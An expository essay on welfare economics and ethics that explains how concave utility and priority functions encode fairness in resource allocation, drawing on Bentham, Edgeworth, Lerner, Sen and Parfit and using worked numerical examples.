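# Concave Utility Functions and Fairness in Resource Allocation

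## Resources, well-being and the meaning of a concave function

A function is concave when each further unit of input adds less to its output than the unit before. In ethics and welfare economics, such functions are the standard formal way to build a concern for fairness into a rule for dividing things up. The rule scores each possible division by adding up one number per person. Because that number grows more slowly as a person's share grows, a unit raises the score most when it goes to someone who has little. Economists use concave functions to study income tax and measure inequality, health planners use them to decide which patients come first, and network engineers use them to share out bandwidth. Their moral meaning depends on whether the input is a person's resources or their well-being, so the two must be kept distinct.

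A resource is whatever there is to divide, such as money, a surgeon's hours or bandwidth. Well-being, which economists usually call utility, is how well a person's life goes. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, the British economist Hugh Dalton (1920) illustrated the difference with rain. Farmers who complain that rain falls unevenly across a region mind the crop the region loses as a result, not the unevenness itself. Dalton thought great inequality of incomes was objectionable for the same kind of reason, because the community loses welfare it could have had.

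Let x be the amount of the resource a person has, and u(x) the person's well-being with that amount. Adding up different people's well-being makes sense only if it is measured on a common scale, so that a gain of 2 is equally large for everyone. How plausible a common scale is depends on the problem. In his textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin accepts one where well-being means the distance from someone's home to a public facility, or the amount of a vitamin that a body needs, but rejects one for a taste in cake or art.

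Marginal utility is the well-being that one more unit of the resource adds. The table uses the square root as an example of u because it makes the arithmetic easy, though it doesn't describe anyone's well-being exactly.

| Resource, x | Well-being, u(x) = √x | Gain from the last 25 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 25 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 2.07 |
| 75 | 8.66 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.34 |

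### Concavity

In this table, more is always better, but each addition raises utility by less than the one before. When u is a smooth curve, this means its slope, called marginal utility, falls as x rises. For the square root, marginal utility is 1/(2√x), which is 0.1 at 25 units and 0.05 at 100, so a small extra amount raises utility twice as much for a person with 25 units as for a person with 100.

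There is also a definition that does not need a slope and therefore covers curves with kinks. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, calls a function f concave if, for any two inputs a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

f((1 − λ)a + λb) ≥ (1 − λ)f(a) + λf(b).

A function is concave if its value at any mixture of a and b is at least the same mixture of its values at a and b. For the square root function, let a = 0 and b = 100, with equal weights (λ = ½). The square root of 50 is about 7.07, whereas the average of the square roots of 0 and 100 is 5. On a graph, a straight line between two points on the curve never rises above it.

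A straight line counts as concave even though its slope never falls, because the condition uses ≥ and the line meets it with equality everywhere. A function is strictly concave if the left side is larger than the right whenever a and b differ, and arguments about fairness require strict concavity.

Strict concavity means that each extra unit of income adds less well-being than the one before, but it doesn't determine how quickly these gains shrink. Dalton first considered a curve on which well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling an income adds the same amount at every level. He thought this assigned too much well-being to large incomes and preferred a constant minus 1/x, which puts a ceiling on well-being. Doubling an income from 50 to 100 adds more well-being than doubling it from 25 to 50 if well-being is the square root of income (2.93 against 2.07), the same amount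 with the logarithm, and half as much with Dalton's preferred curve. All three curves are strictly concave, yet they would justify very different amounts of redistribution when redistribution has a cost.

### Why the sum favours even shares

Suppose two people share 100 units, and each gets well-being u(x) = √x from x units. If one person takes everything, their total well-being is 10. A split of 75 and 25 gives 13.66, and an even split gives the maximum, 14.14. At 75 and 25, transferring a small amount from the richer person to the poorer lowers the richer person's well-being by about 0.058 per unit and raises the poorer person's by 0.1. Such transfers keep raising the total until the slopes of u at the two people's amounts are equal. Because both people have the same curve and its slope falls steadily, this happens only when they have the same amount.

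The argument extends to any number of people. Osborne gives the general statement, Jensen's inequality, which for n people comes to

u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) ≤ n · u(x̄),

where x̄ is the average share. The left side is total well-being under the actual division, and the right side is what the total would be if everybody had the average.

Dalton stated the premises of the result explicitly: well-being adds up across persons, the same income gives everybody the same well-being, marginal welfare falls as income rises, and total income is fixed however it is divided. Concavity is only the third of these. The second, that everybody has the same curve, is easier to doubt. Arthur Pigou included a similar condition in *The Economics of Welfare*, where he argued that a transfer from a rich man to a poor man raises total satisfaction if the two are "of similar temperament".

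### Social welfare functions and the Pigou-Dalton principle

Choosing the division with the largest sum of well-being is total-utility maximisation, the utilitarian rule. It belongs to a larger class. A social welfare function takes an outcome as a list of well-being levels, one for each person, and turns the list into a single number by which to rank outcomes. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, set the utilitarian function

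W = u₁ + … + uₙ

beside the alternative

W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is increasing and strictly concave. In their example Andre is worse off than Beatrice, and a policy can raise the well-being of either by the same amount. The plain sum comes out the same whoever benefits. The sum with g comes out higher if Andre does.

Moulin derives the sum from a condition that economists call separability. If a choice doesn't change some people's well-being, how well off they are should make no difference to it. Any continuous ranking that meets this condition, treats people alike and counts more well-being as better can be written as a sum of g(u), for some increasing function g.

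The concavity of g comes from a further requirement, the Pigou-Dalton principle. Under this principle, a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it keeps the total the same and does not merely reverse the gap or widen it. Dalton stated the principle for incomes, and added that a transfer reduces inequality most when it equals half the difference between the two incomes.

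A sum of strictly concave functions always satisfies the principle, and the proof takes only the mixture formula. Let the worse-off person be at level a and the better-off person at b, and move an amount t from one to the other, with t greater than zero and smaller than b − a. The new levels, a + t and b − t, lie between the old ones, so each is a mixture of a and b. Writing λ for t/(b − a), strict concavity gives

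g(a + t) > (1 − λ)g(a) + λg(b)

g(b − t) > λg(a) + (1 − λ)g(b).

Adding the two lines gives g(a + t) + g(b − t) > g(a) + g(b). Nobody else's term has changed, so the whole sum has risen.

Conversely, as Moulin points out, if such transfers never lower a sum of this form, then g must be concave. With the sum of squares, where g is not concave, well-being levels of 5 and 5 score 50 while levels of 10 and 0 score 100, so the ranking favours giving everything to one person. The plain sum is the borderline case, because a pure transfer of well-being leaves it unchanged, at 10 in this example.

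The principle covers a narrow range of cases. Most real transfers lose some of the amount transferred, and Dalton already noted that the test applies only where the total and the number of people stay fixed. It is also uncertain whether the public agrees with the principle. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that Pigou and Dalton left room for several versions, and that theorists since about 1970 have concentrated on one that may fit badly with how people perceive income inequality. A defender of the principle could accept this claim about public opinion and still hold the principle.

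### Two places for the curve

Dalton's principle is about transfers of income and Moulin's is about transfers of well-being, and a person can accept one without the other. A utilitarian who thinks u is strictly concave will approve of moving income from a richer person to a poorer one of similar temperament, but will be indifferent to moving well-being from one person to another if the total stays the same. This is because the utilitarian treats well-being as a concave function of income, but adds up well-being without applying a further concave function to it.

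If u, the function from resources to well-being, is concave, a hundred pounds does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This is an empirical claim, and it could be false for some goods or people. If g, the priority function from well-being to moral value, is concave, a gain in well-being of a given size matters more when it goes to somebody who is worse off. This is an ethical claim, which philosophers call prioritarianism, and no study of how income affects people's lives could refute it.

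Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of their resources, u(x) = √x. Raising one person from 25 units to 36 lifts their well-being from 5 to 6, and raising another from 81 units to 100 lifts theirs from 9 to 10. Because u is concave, the better-off person needs 19 units for the same gain that the worse-off person gets from 11. Now suppose that the number of units used doesn't matter, but there is only time to help one of the two. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, because the gains in well-being are equal. A prioritarian who uses g(u) = √u values the step from 5 to 6 at 0.21 and the step from 9 to 10 at 0.16, and so helps the worse-off person.

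Much confusion comes from mixing up these two curves, which is easy to do because g(u(x)) is also a concave function of the resource. Osborne proves that an increasing concave function of a concave function is concave. Suppose somebody ranks distributions of money by adding up the fourth roots of incomes. We cannot tell from the ranking alone whether this person thinks that well-being follows the square root of income and moral value the square root of well-being, or that well-being follows the fourth root of income and every unit of well-being counts the same. Economists sometimes leave the matter open. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, describe a well-known result about income distributions as applying to sums of "utility (or evaluation) functions", and the result holds on either reading.

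The two curves have different effects, however. Kaplow (2003), in *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income*, notes that work on income tax and inequality tends to treat them as symmetric. Kaplow finds that the concavity of utility affects the value of redistribution simply and directly, while the concavity of the welfare function has a subtler influence that may in some cases be slight. This can happen because a more sharply concave u brings people's levels of well-being proportionally closer together, which reduces the effect of g. Compare people with 25 and 100 units, and let g(u) = √u. If well-being rose in proportion to the resource, g would make a unit count twice as much for the poorer person. If well-being instead follows the square root of the resource, the two people have levels of 5 and 10, and g makes a unit count only 1.41 times as much for the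 poorer person, on top of the factor of 2 that comes from u.

People who are not economists seem to conflate the curves too. *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001) reports two studies in which subjects judged distributions of money or of years of life, rated the utility of individual outcomes, and then judged distributions of those ratings. The ratings already rose more and more slowly as the goods increased. Yet when subjects judged distributions of the ratings, they were less sensitive to differences at the high end, as they had been with the goods. Greene and Baron conclude that people extend an intuition about goods to utility itself. The subjects may have been confused, but their answers alone do not prove it, since a convinced prioritarian would have judged the distributions in much the same way.

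The main application of these ideas is in health care, where the unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) in healthcare decision making* (2026), from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives an invented example. Helen's illness puts her quality of life at 0.61, and she has three years to live, or 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. The cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment over existing care divided by the extra QALYs. If Helen's treatment cost £90,600 more than existing care, the cost per QALY would be £30,000. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the National Health Service in England, compares this figure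 with a threshold, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026. QALYs measure only health, not the whole of well-being, but a plain total of them, like the utilitarian sum, counts each unit equally, whether it goes to the sickest patient or to one who is nearly well.

The curve expresses an old idea, held by Jeremy Bentham, that each addition to a fortune adds less happiness than the one before. Francis Edgeworth put the argument in mathematical form in the late nineteenth century, and Pigou and Dalton derived their claims about income transfers from it in the early twentieth. In 1970 Anthony Atkinson gave economists a single parameter for how averse a society is to inequality. A 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit began the wide debate over whether benefits to the worse off matter more in themselves.

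## Why maximising total utility already favours equal shares, and when it does not

When everyone has the same concave utility function, dividing a fixed stock equally maximises total utility, by Jensen's inequality. When people's utility functions differ, a planner needs the more general rule of comparing their marginal utilities.

Suppose a planner has X units to divide among n people. Person i gets xᵢ units and has well-being uᵢ(xᵢ), and the planner wants to make the total

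u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), with x₁ + … + xₙ = X,

as large as possible. If one person has a higher marginal utility than another, moving a small amount d to that person from the other raises the total by about d times the difference between their slopes. A division that leaves room for such a move can't be the best one. At the best division, therefore, everybody who receives anything has the same marginal utility, λ:

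uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ.

When total utility is at its maximum, the utility curves of everyone who receives something have the same slope, λ, and anyone who receives nothing has a slope of λ or less at zero. Concavity guarantees that any division meeting these conditions has the greatest total. When the curves grow steeper, as they do if each person's utility is the square of their share, a division with equal slopes can have the smallest total.

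When everybody has the same strictly concave utility curve, maximising total utility gives each person an equal share, X/n. The maximisation itself requires only equal marginal utility. Amounts and well-being also come out equal only because the curves are the same.

### Bentham and Pigou on transfers

Jeremy Bentham stated the premise as an axiom for legislators in *Pannomial Fragments*. Every particle of wealth brings some happiness, but "the second will produce less than the first, the third than the second". Bentham doubted that ten thousand times the wealth would bring even twice the happiness. From that guess, he calculated that a legislator with 10,000 particles to give away would produce 5,000 times as much happiness by giving one each to 10,000 people as by giving them all to one person.

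Bentham then applied the axiom to transfers. Taking £1 a year from someone with £100,000 and giving it to someone with £10 adds to total happiness. He thought that giving it to someone with £99,999 instead would reduce the total. The axiom alone doesn't support this second claim, because the two people only swap incomes, so the total stays the same if they share a utility curve. The claim also depends on a belief he expressed elsewhere, that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.

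Bentham concluded that if only these direct effects mattered, a new constitution would be justified in taking wealth from the richest until fortunes were equal or almost equal. But he rejected levelling because he thought everyone with property would live in alarm, and people who could not count on enjoying what they produced would stop working. He preferred a society with many small steps in wealth between the poorest and the richest.

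A century later Pigou argued that a transfer from rich to poor allows "more intense wants, to be satisfied at the expense of less intense wants", provided it does not shrink the national dividend, the country's total real income. He also thought the case for transfers was stronger than diminishing marginal utility alone implies, because much of what rich people enjoy about a large income is having more than others, and they keep that enjoyment if all large incomes fall together. *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality* (1979), a review of such arguments, likewise suggests that they support a high degree of income equality.

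### When people differ in what they gain

Edgeworth accepted the premise but drew a different conclusion. His first postulate about distribution in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) is that "the rate of increase of pleasure decreases as its means increase", but he did not assume that people are alike. By his definition, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if the same amount of means brings that person more pleasure and the same addition brings a greater increase in pleasure.

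Edgeworth then imagined handing out means in small increments. The first goes to one of the most capable people and the next to another of them, because the first person would now gain less from it. Eventually the most capable have so much that a further increment does more good to someone in the next group down, so that group begins to receive means too. People of equal capacity end up with equal means, and "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means". Two years later, in *Mathematical Psychics*, he compared the problem to sharing fuel among engines of unequal efficiency to get the most energy.

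For example, Ana and Bo have 100 units to share. Ana gets well-being 2√x from x units, and Bo gets √y from y units, so any given amount does twice as much for Ana. Their marginal utilities are 1/√x and 1/(2√y). Total well-being is highest when these are equal, which happens when √x = 2√y, so Ana gets four times as much as Bo.

| Division (Ana, Bo) | Ana's well-being | Bo's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
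| 50, 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| 80, 20 | 17.89 | 4.47 | 22.36 |

Although both curves are strictly concave, the total is greatest when Bo, who gains less from resources, also has far less of them. Compared with equal shares, this division raises the total by about 5 per cent but reduces Bo's well-being by more than a third. Ana is twice as well off as Bo under equal shares and four times as well off under the utilitarian division. With square-root curves, someone who is k times as efficient gets k² times the resources and ends up with k² times the well-being. Concavity still limits the inequality, since Ana would get everything if the curves were replaced by the straight lines 2x and y. Applying a concave priority function to well-being would move the division back towards Bo.

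Edgeworth applied the argument to politics, and thought that supposed differences in capacity gave a utilitarian ground for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He admitted that some of his applications relied on supposed rather than ascertained differences. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) places these ideas in a project to ground utilitarianism in evolutionary biology and in psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. Edgeworth also expected the best division to approach equality in a famine, because no refined pleasure could outweigh extreme privation. That depends on the shape of the utility curves, though. For Ana and Bo, the best division is four to one even when there is only a single unit to share.

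Pigou answered the claim that the rich are better at enjoying money by arguing that tastes adapt to circumstances. He thought that people develop the capacity to enjoy a higher income if it lasts, especially if a new generation grows up with it. He conceded that poor people who suddenly receive more may at first spend it badly, and that the case for transfers would be seriously doubtful if rich and poor were two races with different mental constitutions. His argument is a good reply to a defence of class privilege, but it does not cover someone whose lower capacity comes from an illness or impairment that no income will remove.

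### A planner who cannot tell who is who

The economist Abba Lerner granted that capacities differ, but argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that a planner should still divide income equally, because the planner cannot know whose capacity is greater. Suppose that one of our two people has the curve 2√x and the other √x, and the planner has no idea which is which. A division of 80 and 20 gives a total of 22.36 if the larger share goes to the right person and 17.89 if it goes to the wrong one, an average of 20.12. Equal shares give 21.21 either way. Because the curves are concave, a wrong guess lowers the total by more (3.32) than a right guess raises it (1.15).

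For the general proof, suppose there are n people and n concave curves, and every way of matching curves to people is equally likely. Under any division, the expected well-being from a given curve is its average value over the n incomes. By Jensen's inequality, this average cannot exceed the curve's value at the mean income. This holds for every curve, so no division has a higher expected total than the equal one.

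Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, identified five assumptions that the argument needs. Three of them are also among Dalton's premises: satisfactions add up across people, marginal utility falls as income rises, and total income is fixed. The other two take the place of Dalton's premise that everybody has the same curve:

- Each person's satisfaction depends only on their own income.
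- When incomes are unequal, how much a person receives is statistically independent of their capacity to enjoy it.

Friedman used the assumption about capacity in place of Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance", which many economists found suspect. If we group people by their utility curves, and income is independent of capacity, every group has the same average income. Equal shares give the greatest total utility within each group, so the best division gives everyone in society that average. Friedman's version replaces a claim about what ignorance implies with a factual claim that could be false, for instance if people who enjoy income more work harder to get it.

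Ian Little objected to Lerner's own version: "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." On this view, a planner who doesn't know who has which curve is not justified in treating the possibilities as equally likely. One response avoids using probabilities. Amartya Sen proved that, if anybody might have any of the curves and well-being has a lower limit, equal division makes the worst possible total as high as it can be. In the example, the worst total is 21.21 with equal shares and 17.89 with shares of 80 and 20. But choosing by the worst case is very cautious. It favours a certain but tiny benefit over an option that is slightly worse in one case out of a hundred and much better in the other ninety-nine.

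Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, takes a middle position, treating complete ignorance as entertaining every possible probability at once. The result depends on the decision rule. One permissive rule allows any division that is best under at least one of the probabilities, so Ana and Bo could receive anything from 20 and 80 to 80 and 20, including equal shares. Stewart finds that a fairly wide range of rules permit equal division, and that some rules, given further conditions on social welfare, permit only equal division. But some of the rules also permit divisions that look very unjust, which casts doubt on the inference that a division is fair because a planner could choose it in ignorance.

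Sen's version of the theorem holds for any social welfare function that is increasing, concave and treats people alike, not only for the sum of individual well-being. According to *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007), Lerner's approach is also limited to comparing distributions with the same mean, and works only when there are as many possible utility curves as people.

Real planners usually know something about people's utility curves, and the argument for equal shares weakens as they learn more. If the planner is 60 per cent sure that Ana has the steeper curve, the expected total is greatest when she gets about 57 units and Bo gets 43. If the planner is certain, the best split is again 80 and 20.

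Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof elegant but objected to treating each consumer as a "separate island of satisfaction". A neighbour's handsome house may please people who walk past it, and a neighbour's diamond ring may make them envious. Such effects don't systematically favour inequality. Pigou's point about relative income describes an effect of the same kind, which strengthens the case for transfers.

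Incentives are a more serious objection to equal shares, and Lerner himself dropped the assumption of a fixed total. He wrote that equality must be balanced against incentives that increase the income available to divide. Suppose that two people with the same square-root utility function have unequal incomes, and that a quarter of every transfer is lost because people work less. Transfers then stop raising total utility once the poorer person has 56 per cent of the richer person's income. Friedman added that the method of redistribution matters, because incomes result from the process that directs labour and capital to their uses. He suggested that training people or taxing inheritances may interfere less with production than redistributing income directly.

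### The utility monster and the disabled person

Friedman objected mainly that Lerner's conclusion depends on ignorance of people's capacity for satisfaction. He argued that this capacity is meaningless unless someone could in principle measure it. He therefore supposed that someone does, and finds a hundred Americans who are such efficient "pleasure machines" that total utility is greatest when each has ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman expected Lerner to reject that division, and inferred that people like Lerner value equality more fundamentally than the total utility from which they claim to derive it. If each person's utility is proportional to the square root of income, the hundred would need to be only a hundred times as efficient as the next person for that division to maximise the total.

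The philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case, the utility monster, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It gains more from everything it receives than others lose by giving it up. If the aim is the greatest total, everyone should sacrifice themselves to it. Concave curves only partly prevent this. The monster still gets the whole stock if its curve, when it holds everything, is at least as steep as everyone else's at zero. Square-root curves rule this out because they are infinitely steep at zero, but the monster can still get nearly everything. If 99 people have the curve √x and one has 100√x, that one gets 99 per cent of the stock.

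A utilitarian can reply that no such creature exists and that our intuitions about it are unreliable. Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) gives an example that is much harder to dismiss, in which a person, because of a disability, gets half as much well-being from any income as somebody else. Ana and Bo fit this description exactly. Bo is already worse off at equal incomes, and the utilitarian division moves more than half of his income to Ana. Sen proposed the weak equity axiom as a minimal condition to rule this out. It requires that if one person is worse off than another at every level of income, the best division gives that person more income.

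Sen's axiom specifies only who should get more. In *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005) also limit how much more. They call a person disabled relative to another if the person needs more wealth to reach the same level of welfare, and they require that nobody be ahead of anybody else in both wealth and welfare. They call this condition priority, though it involves no priority function. It ensures that the disabled person gets at least as much wealth as the other, which is slightly weaker than Sen's requirement. In the example, Bo must get between 50 and 80 units. With fewer, he would be behind Ana in both wealth and welfare, and with more, he would be ahead in both. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer want the limit because equalising welfare may require giving nearly everything to people with very severe disabilities, which can seem unfair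 to the rest.

Maximising total utility doesn't always give a disabled person a smaller share. The effect depends on how the disability changes the slope of the person's utility curve. In the table below, Ana's well-being is always 2√x, and Bo is worse off than Ana at any equal share.

| Effect of Bo's condition | Bo's well-being | Division with the greatest total (Ana, Bo) | Resulting well-being (Ana, Bo) |
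|---|---|---|---|
| Halves well-being at every level | √y | 80, 20 | 17.89, 4.47 |
| Lowers well-being by 5 at every level | 2√y − 5 | 50, 50 | 14.14, 9.14 |
| Uses up the first 20 units | 2√(y − 20), or 0 below 20 units | 40, 60 | 12.65, 12.65 |

A constant pain that money cannot relieve is like the middle row. It makes Bo worse off without changing what another unit would do for him, so he gets no compensation. If the condition mainly imposes costs, such as a wheelchair or a carer, another unit does more for Bo than for Ana at equal incomes, and the utilitarian compensates him in full. He may still lose this compensation when resources are scarce. In the last row, Bo's curve is flat up to 20 units, so it is not concave overall, and with fewer than 40 units to divide, giving Ana everything maximises total utility. Army medics reason this way when they spend no time on the soldiers least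 likely to survive so that they can return as many as possible to battle. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer cite such triage as violating their condition.

### One curve for everybody

A planner can avoid the 80 and 20 division by ignoring individual utility curves and applying the same concave function to everyone's resources. Bentham set aside differences in sensibility because he thought no general claim about wealth and happiness would hold otherwise. Applied economists do the same when they apply one function to everyone's income and add up the results.

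Piacquadio (2016) explains two ways to read such a sum in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*. On the usual reading, the function describes how well-being depends on income, and everybody has the same one because people are alike. On the other reading, society chooses the function to be fair. It uses one function for everybody so that swapping two people's incomes does not change the sum. It makes the function increasing so that a gain for all counts as an improvement, and concave so that transfers from richer to poorer people also count as improvements. The two readings lead to the same policies if the curvature is the same.

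The second reading makes no factual claim about people's capacities, so evidence that people differ doesn't refute it. It also resolves the cases that troubled Friedman and Nozick. Ana and Bo get 50 units each, a utility monster gets the same share as anyone else, and nobody can get more by professing refined tastes.

However, the planner also ignores differences in need. If Bo's condition uses up his first 20 units, equal shares leave him with well-being of 10.95 against Ana's 14.14, whereas plain total-utility maximisation would have given them equal well-being. A rule that protects Bo when his disability reduces the well-being he gets from resources can therefore hurt him when it gives him extra needs. Equal shares also violate Sen's axiom in both cases, because Bo never gets more than Ana. Piacquadio excludes special needs from his analysis and leaves them to later work.

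Yet using people's actual utility curves requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the result. Piacquadio imagines two analysts, Dana and Terrence, who both correctly understand everyone's preferences between consumption and leisure. They compute different optimal policies because Dana enters consumption in dollars and Terrence in thousands of dollars. With their formulas, using dollars instead of thousands multiplies one person's utility by 100 and the other's by 10, so Dana gives the first person ten times as much relative weight as Terrence does.

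### Fair utilitarianism

In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) seek a utility scale that respects differences between people without letting them produce arbitrary priorities. They consider it unrealistic to assume that everyone has the same utility curve, since people differ substantially in their aversion to risk. They start from each person's choices among risky prospects, which reveal a curve whose expected value the person maximises. The curve bends more sharply for people who are more risk-averse. But choices don't fix the scale, because doubling every value on a person's curve leaves their choices unchanged.

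A common solution sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber object that priorities then depend erratically on the exact shape of the curves. A variant that sets well-being at 1 on the poverty line has an odder result: a very risk-averse person just below the line can have less claim to an extra unit than a less risk-averse person just above it. Their alternative is to divide each curve by its slope at the poverty line, z, and maximise the sum of

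uᵢ(xᵢ) / uᵢ′(z).

Everybody now has a marginal utility of 1 at the poverty line. Because the curves are concave, marginal utility is at least 1 below the line and at most 1 above it. A lossless transfer from somebody above the line to somebody below it therefore never lowers total utility, provided neither person crosses the line.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this is the only way to satisfy both of two conditions, provided that the population is fixed, nobody is fond of risk, and society ranks risky prospects by an expected value. The first condition is that such transfers never make things worse. The second is the Pareto principle, under which society prefers one prospect to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. They also show why the guarantee covers only transfers across the poverty line. To approve of transfers between any two unequal incomes, the planner would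 need everyone's slopes to agree at every income level, which is impossible when people's attitudes to risk differ.

Suppose the poverty line is 40 units, and one person's choices reveal a square-root utility curve while another's reveal a logarithmic one, which implies more risk aversion. With 100 units to divide, the rule gives them about 54 and 46 respectively, so both are above the line. With only 60 units, it gives them about 27 and 33. The more risk-averse person gets the larger share when units are scarce and the smaller share when they are plentiful, but the line limits the inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that, in general, everyone reaches the line if there is enough for that, and nobody rises above it if there isn't. If utility is instead scaled from 0 to 1, some combinations of preferences give one person nearly everything.

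The rule gives Ana and Bo 50 units each, whatever the poverty line, because their curves differ only by a factor of 2 and dividing by the slope at z removes that factor. This is reasonable if the factor was an accident of measurement. If it represents a disability that halves what Bo gets from everything but leaves his attitude to risk unchanged, the rule fails to account for the disability, just as a stipulated curve does. Fleurbaey and Zuber allow x to be a broader measure of how people fare than income, so a planner could count only what Bo has left after paying the costs of his condition. The planner would then have to decide how much each condition takes away before drawing any curve.

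## Giving extra weight to the worse off

Bo gets half as much well-being as Ana from any income, so a planner who maximises total well-being gives him only 20 of their 100 units of income. Fleurbaey and Zuber avoid this result by rescaling his utility curve. Prioritarians keep his curve unchanged and have the planner give more weight to gains in well-being for people who have less of it.

### Parfit's priority view

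*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) begins with a choice that the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined facing as a parent. One of his two children is healthy, and the other has a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the child with the handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives the two options illustrative levels of well-being.

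| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian chooses the suburb because the first child gains 5 there and the second loses only 1. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, and called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit saw that two different concerns could motivate this decision. Someone might want to reduce the inequality between the children, or might want to help a child who is badly off, which would be just as urgent if that child had no siblings.

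Parfit developed the concern for people who are badly off into what he called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." How badly off they are depends on their absolute level of well-being. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high up a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

Parfit wrote that, just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, well-being has "diminishing marginal moral importance". Utilitarians favour the worse off only where resources do more for them, and Bo gets less from each unit than Ana does. Prioritarians still give Bo's gains extra weight.

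The view leaves open whether "worse off" refers to a person's whole life or to how they are faring now. Parfit imagined a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness among the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. Everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that much relief. The rich have better lives overall and would gain less, so someone who still chooses to relieve their illness is giving priority to urgent needs. Parfit did not find this priority absurd, but he set it aside.

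### The formula and its axioms

In *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug express prioritarianism as the sum W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where each u is one person's lifetime well-being and the priority function g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. If well-being is measurable on a common scale and the ranking covers every pair of outcomes, any ranking that meets six conditions has this form. Parfit did not write the formula down, but Adler and Holtug find most of the conditions at least implicit in his lecture.

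| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both | Counting anything except well-being |
| Strong Pareto | An outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one | Preferring equality that harms some people and helps nobody |
| Anonymity | Swapping two people's levels makes no difference | Favouring particular people or classes |
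| Pigou-Dalton | A pure transfer of well-being to a worse-off person that narrows the gap is an improvement | The plain sum of well-being |
| Separability | The levels of unaffected people make no difference | Weights that depend on a person's rank |
| Continuity | A small enough change in everyone's level never overturns a strict preference | Absolute priority for the worst off |

Utilitarians accept every condition here except Pigou-Dalton, because a pure transfer leaves the total unchanged. Adler defends that condition by asking who has a claim to each outcome. In a pure transfer from Iris to the worse-off Juan, Iris has a claim against the transfer, Juan has a claim to it, and both have the same amount of well-being at stake. If a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim, Juan's must be stronger. A utilitarian can deny that it has any effect and propose instead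 that when one person gains, another loses and nobody else is affected, the change is an improvement if and only if the gain is larger than the loss. Together with the Pareto conditions and anonymity, this condition leads to utilitarianism. Neither side can expect to persuade the other with its own condition, because each condition is very close to the theory it supports.

The six conditions fix the general shape of g but not how sharply it bends. Adler and Norheim describe a convenient family of functions, which Atkinson first used to measure inequality of income:

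g(u) = u^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or log u when γ = 1.

Here γ (gamma) is zero or more, and well-being must be positive. A small gain to someone at well-being level u has weight 1/u^γ, so it counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to someone who is twice as well off. If γ is 0, a gain counts the same whoever receives it, and the ranking is utilitarian. If γ is 2, the gain to the worse-off person counts four times as much.

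In Nagel's choice, with Parfit's numbers, moving to the city is better only if γ is above about 1.9. A prioritarian who uses the square root (γ = ½) or the logarithm (γ = 1) gives the second child extra weight but would still move to the suburb.

### Ana and Bo under a priority function

Ana's well-being is 2√x and Bo's is √y, and they have 100 units between them. At the best division, one more unit must add the same moral value whichever of them gets it. The value it adds is the person's marginal utility multiplied by the weight at their level of well-being, so

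(2√x)^(−γ) · 1/√x = (√y)^(−γ) · 1/(2√y),

which simplifies to

x/y = 4^((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)).

| γ | Resources (Ana, Bo) | Well-being (Ana, Bo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 20 | 17.89, 4.47 |
| ½ | 61, 39 | 15.67, 6.22 |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 14.14, 7.07 |
| 2 | 39, 61 | 12.43, 7.83 |
| Limit as γ grows | 20, 80 | 8.94, 8.94 |

With mild priority (γ below 1), Bo still gets less than Ana, because his lower efficiency outweighs his lower level of well-being. The two effects cancel when γ is 1, and the shares are equal. The logarithm of 2√x is log 2 plus the logarithm of √x, so Ana's advantage adds the same constant to every division and does not affect the choice. Sen's weak equity axiom requires that Bo get more than Ana, so in this example it holds only if γ is above 1. As γ grows, the division approaches the maximin division, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible and here equalises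 well-being.

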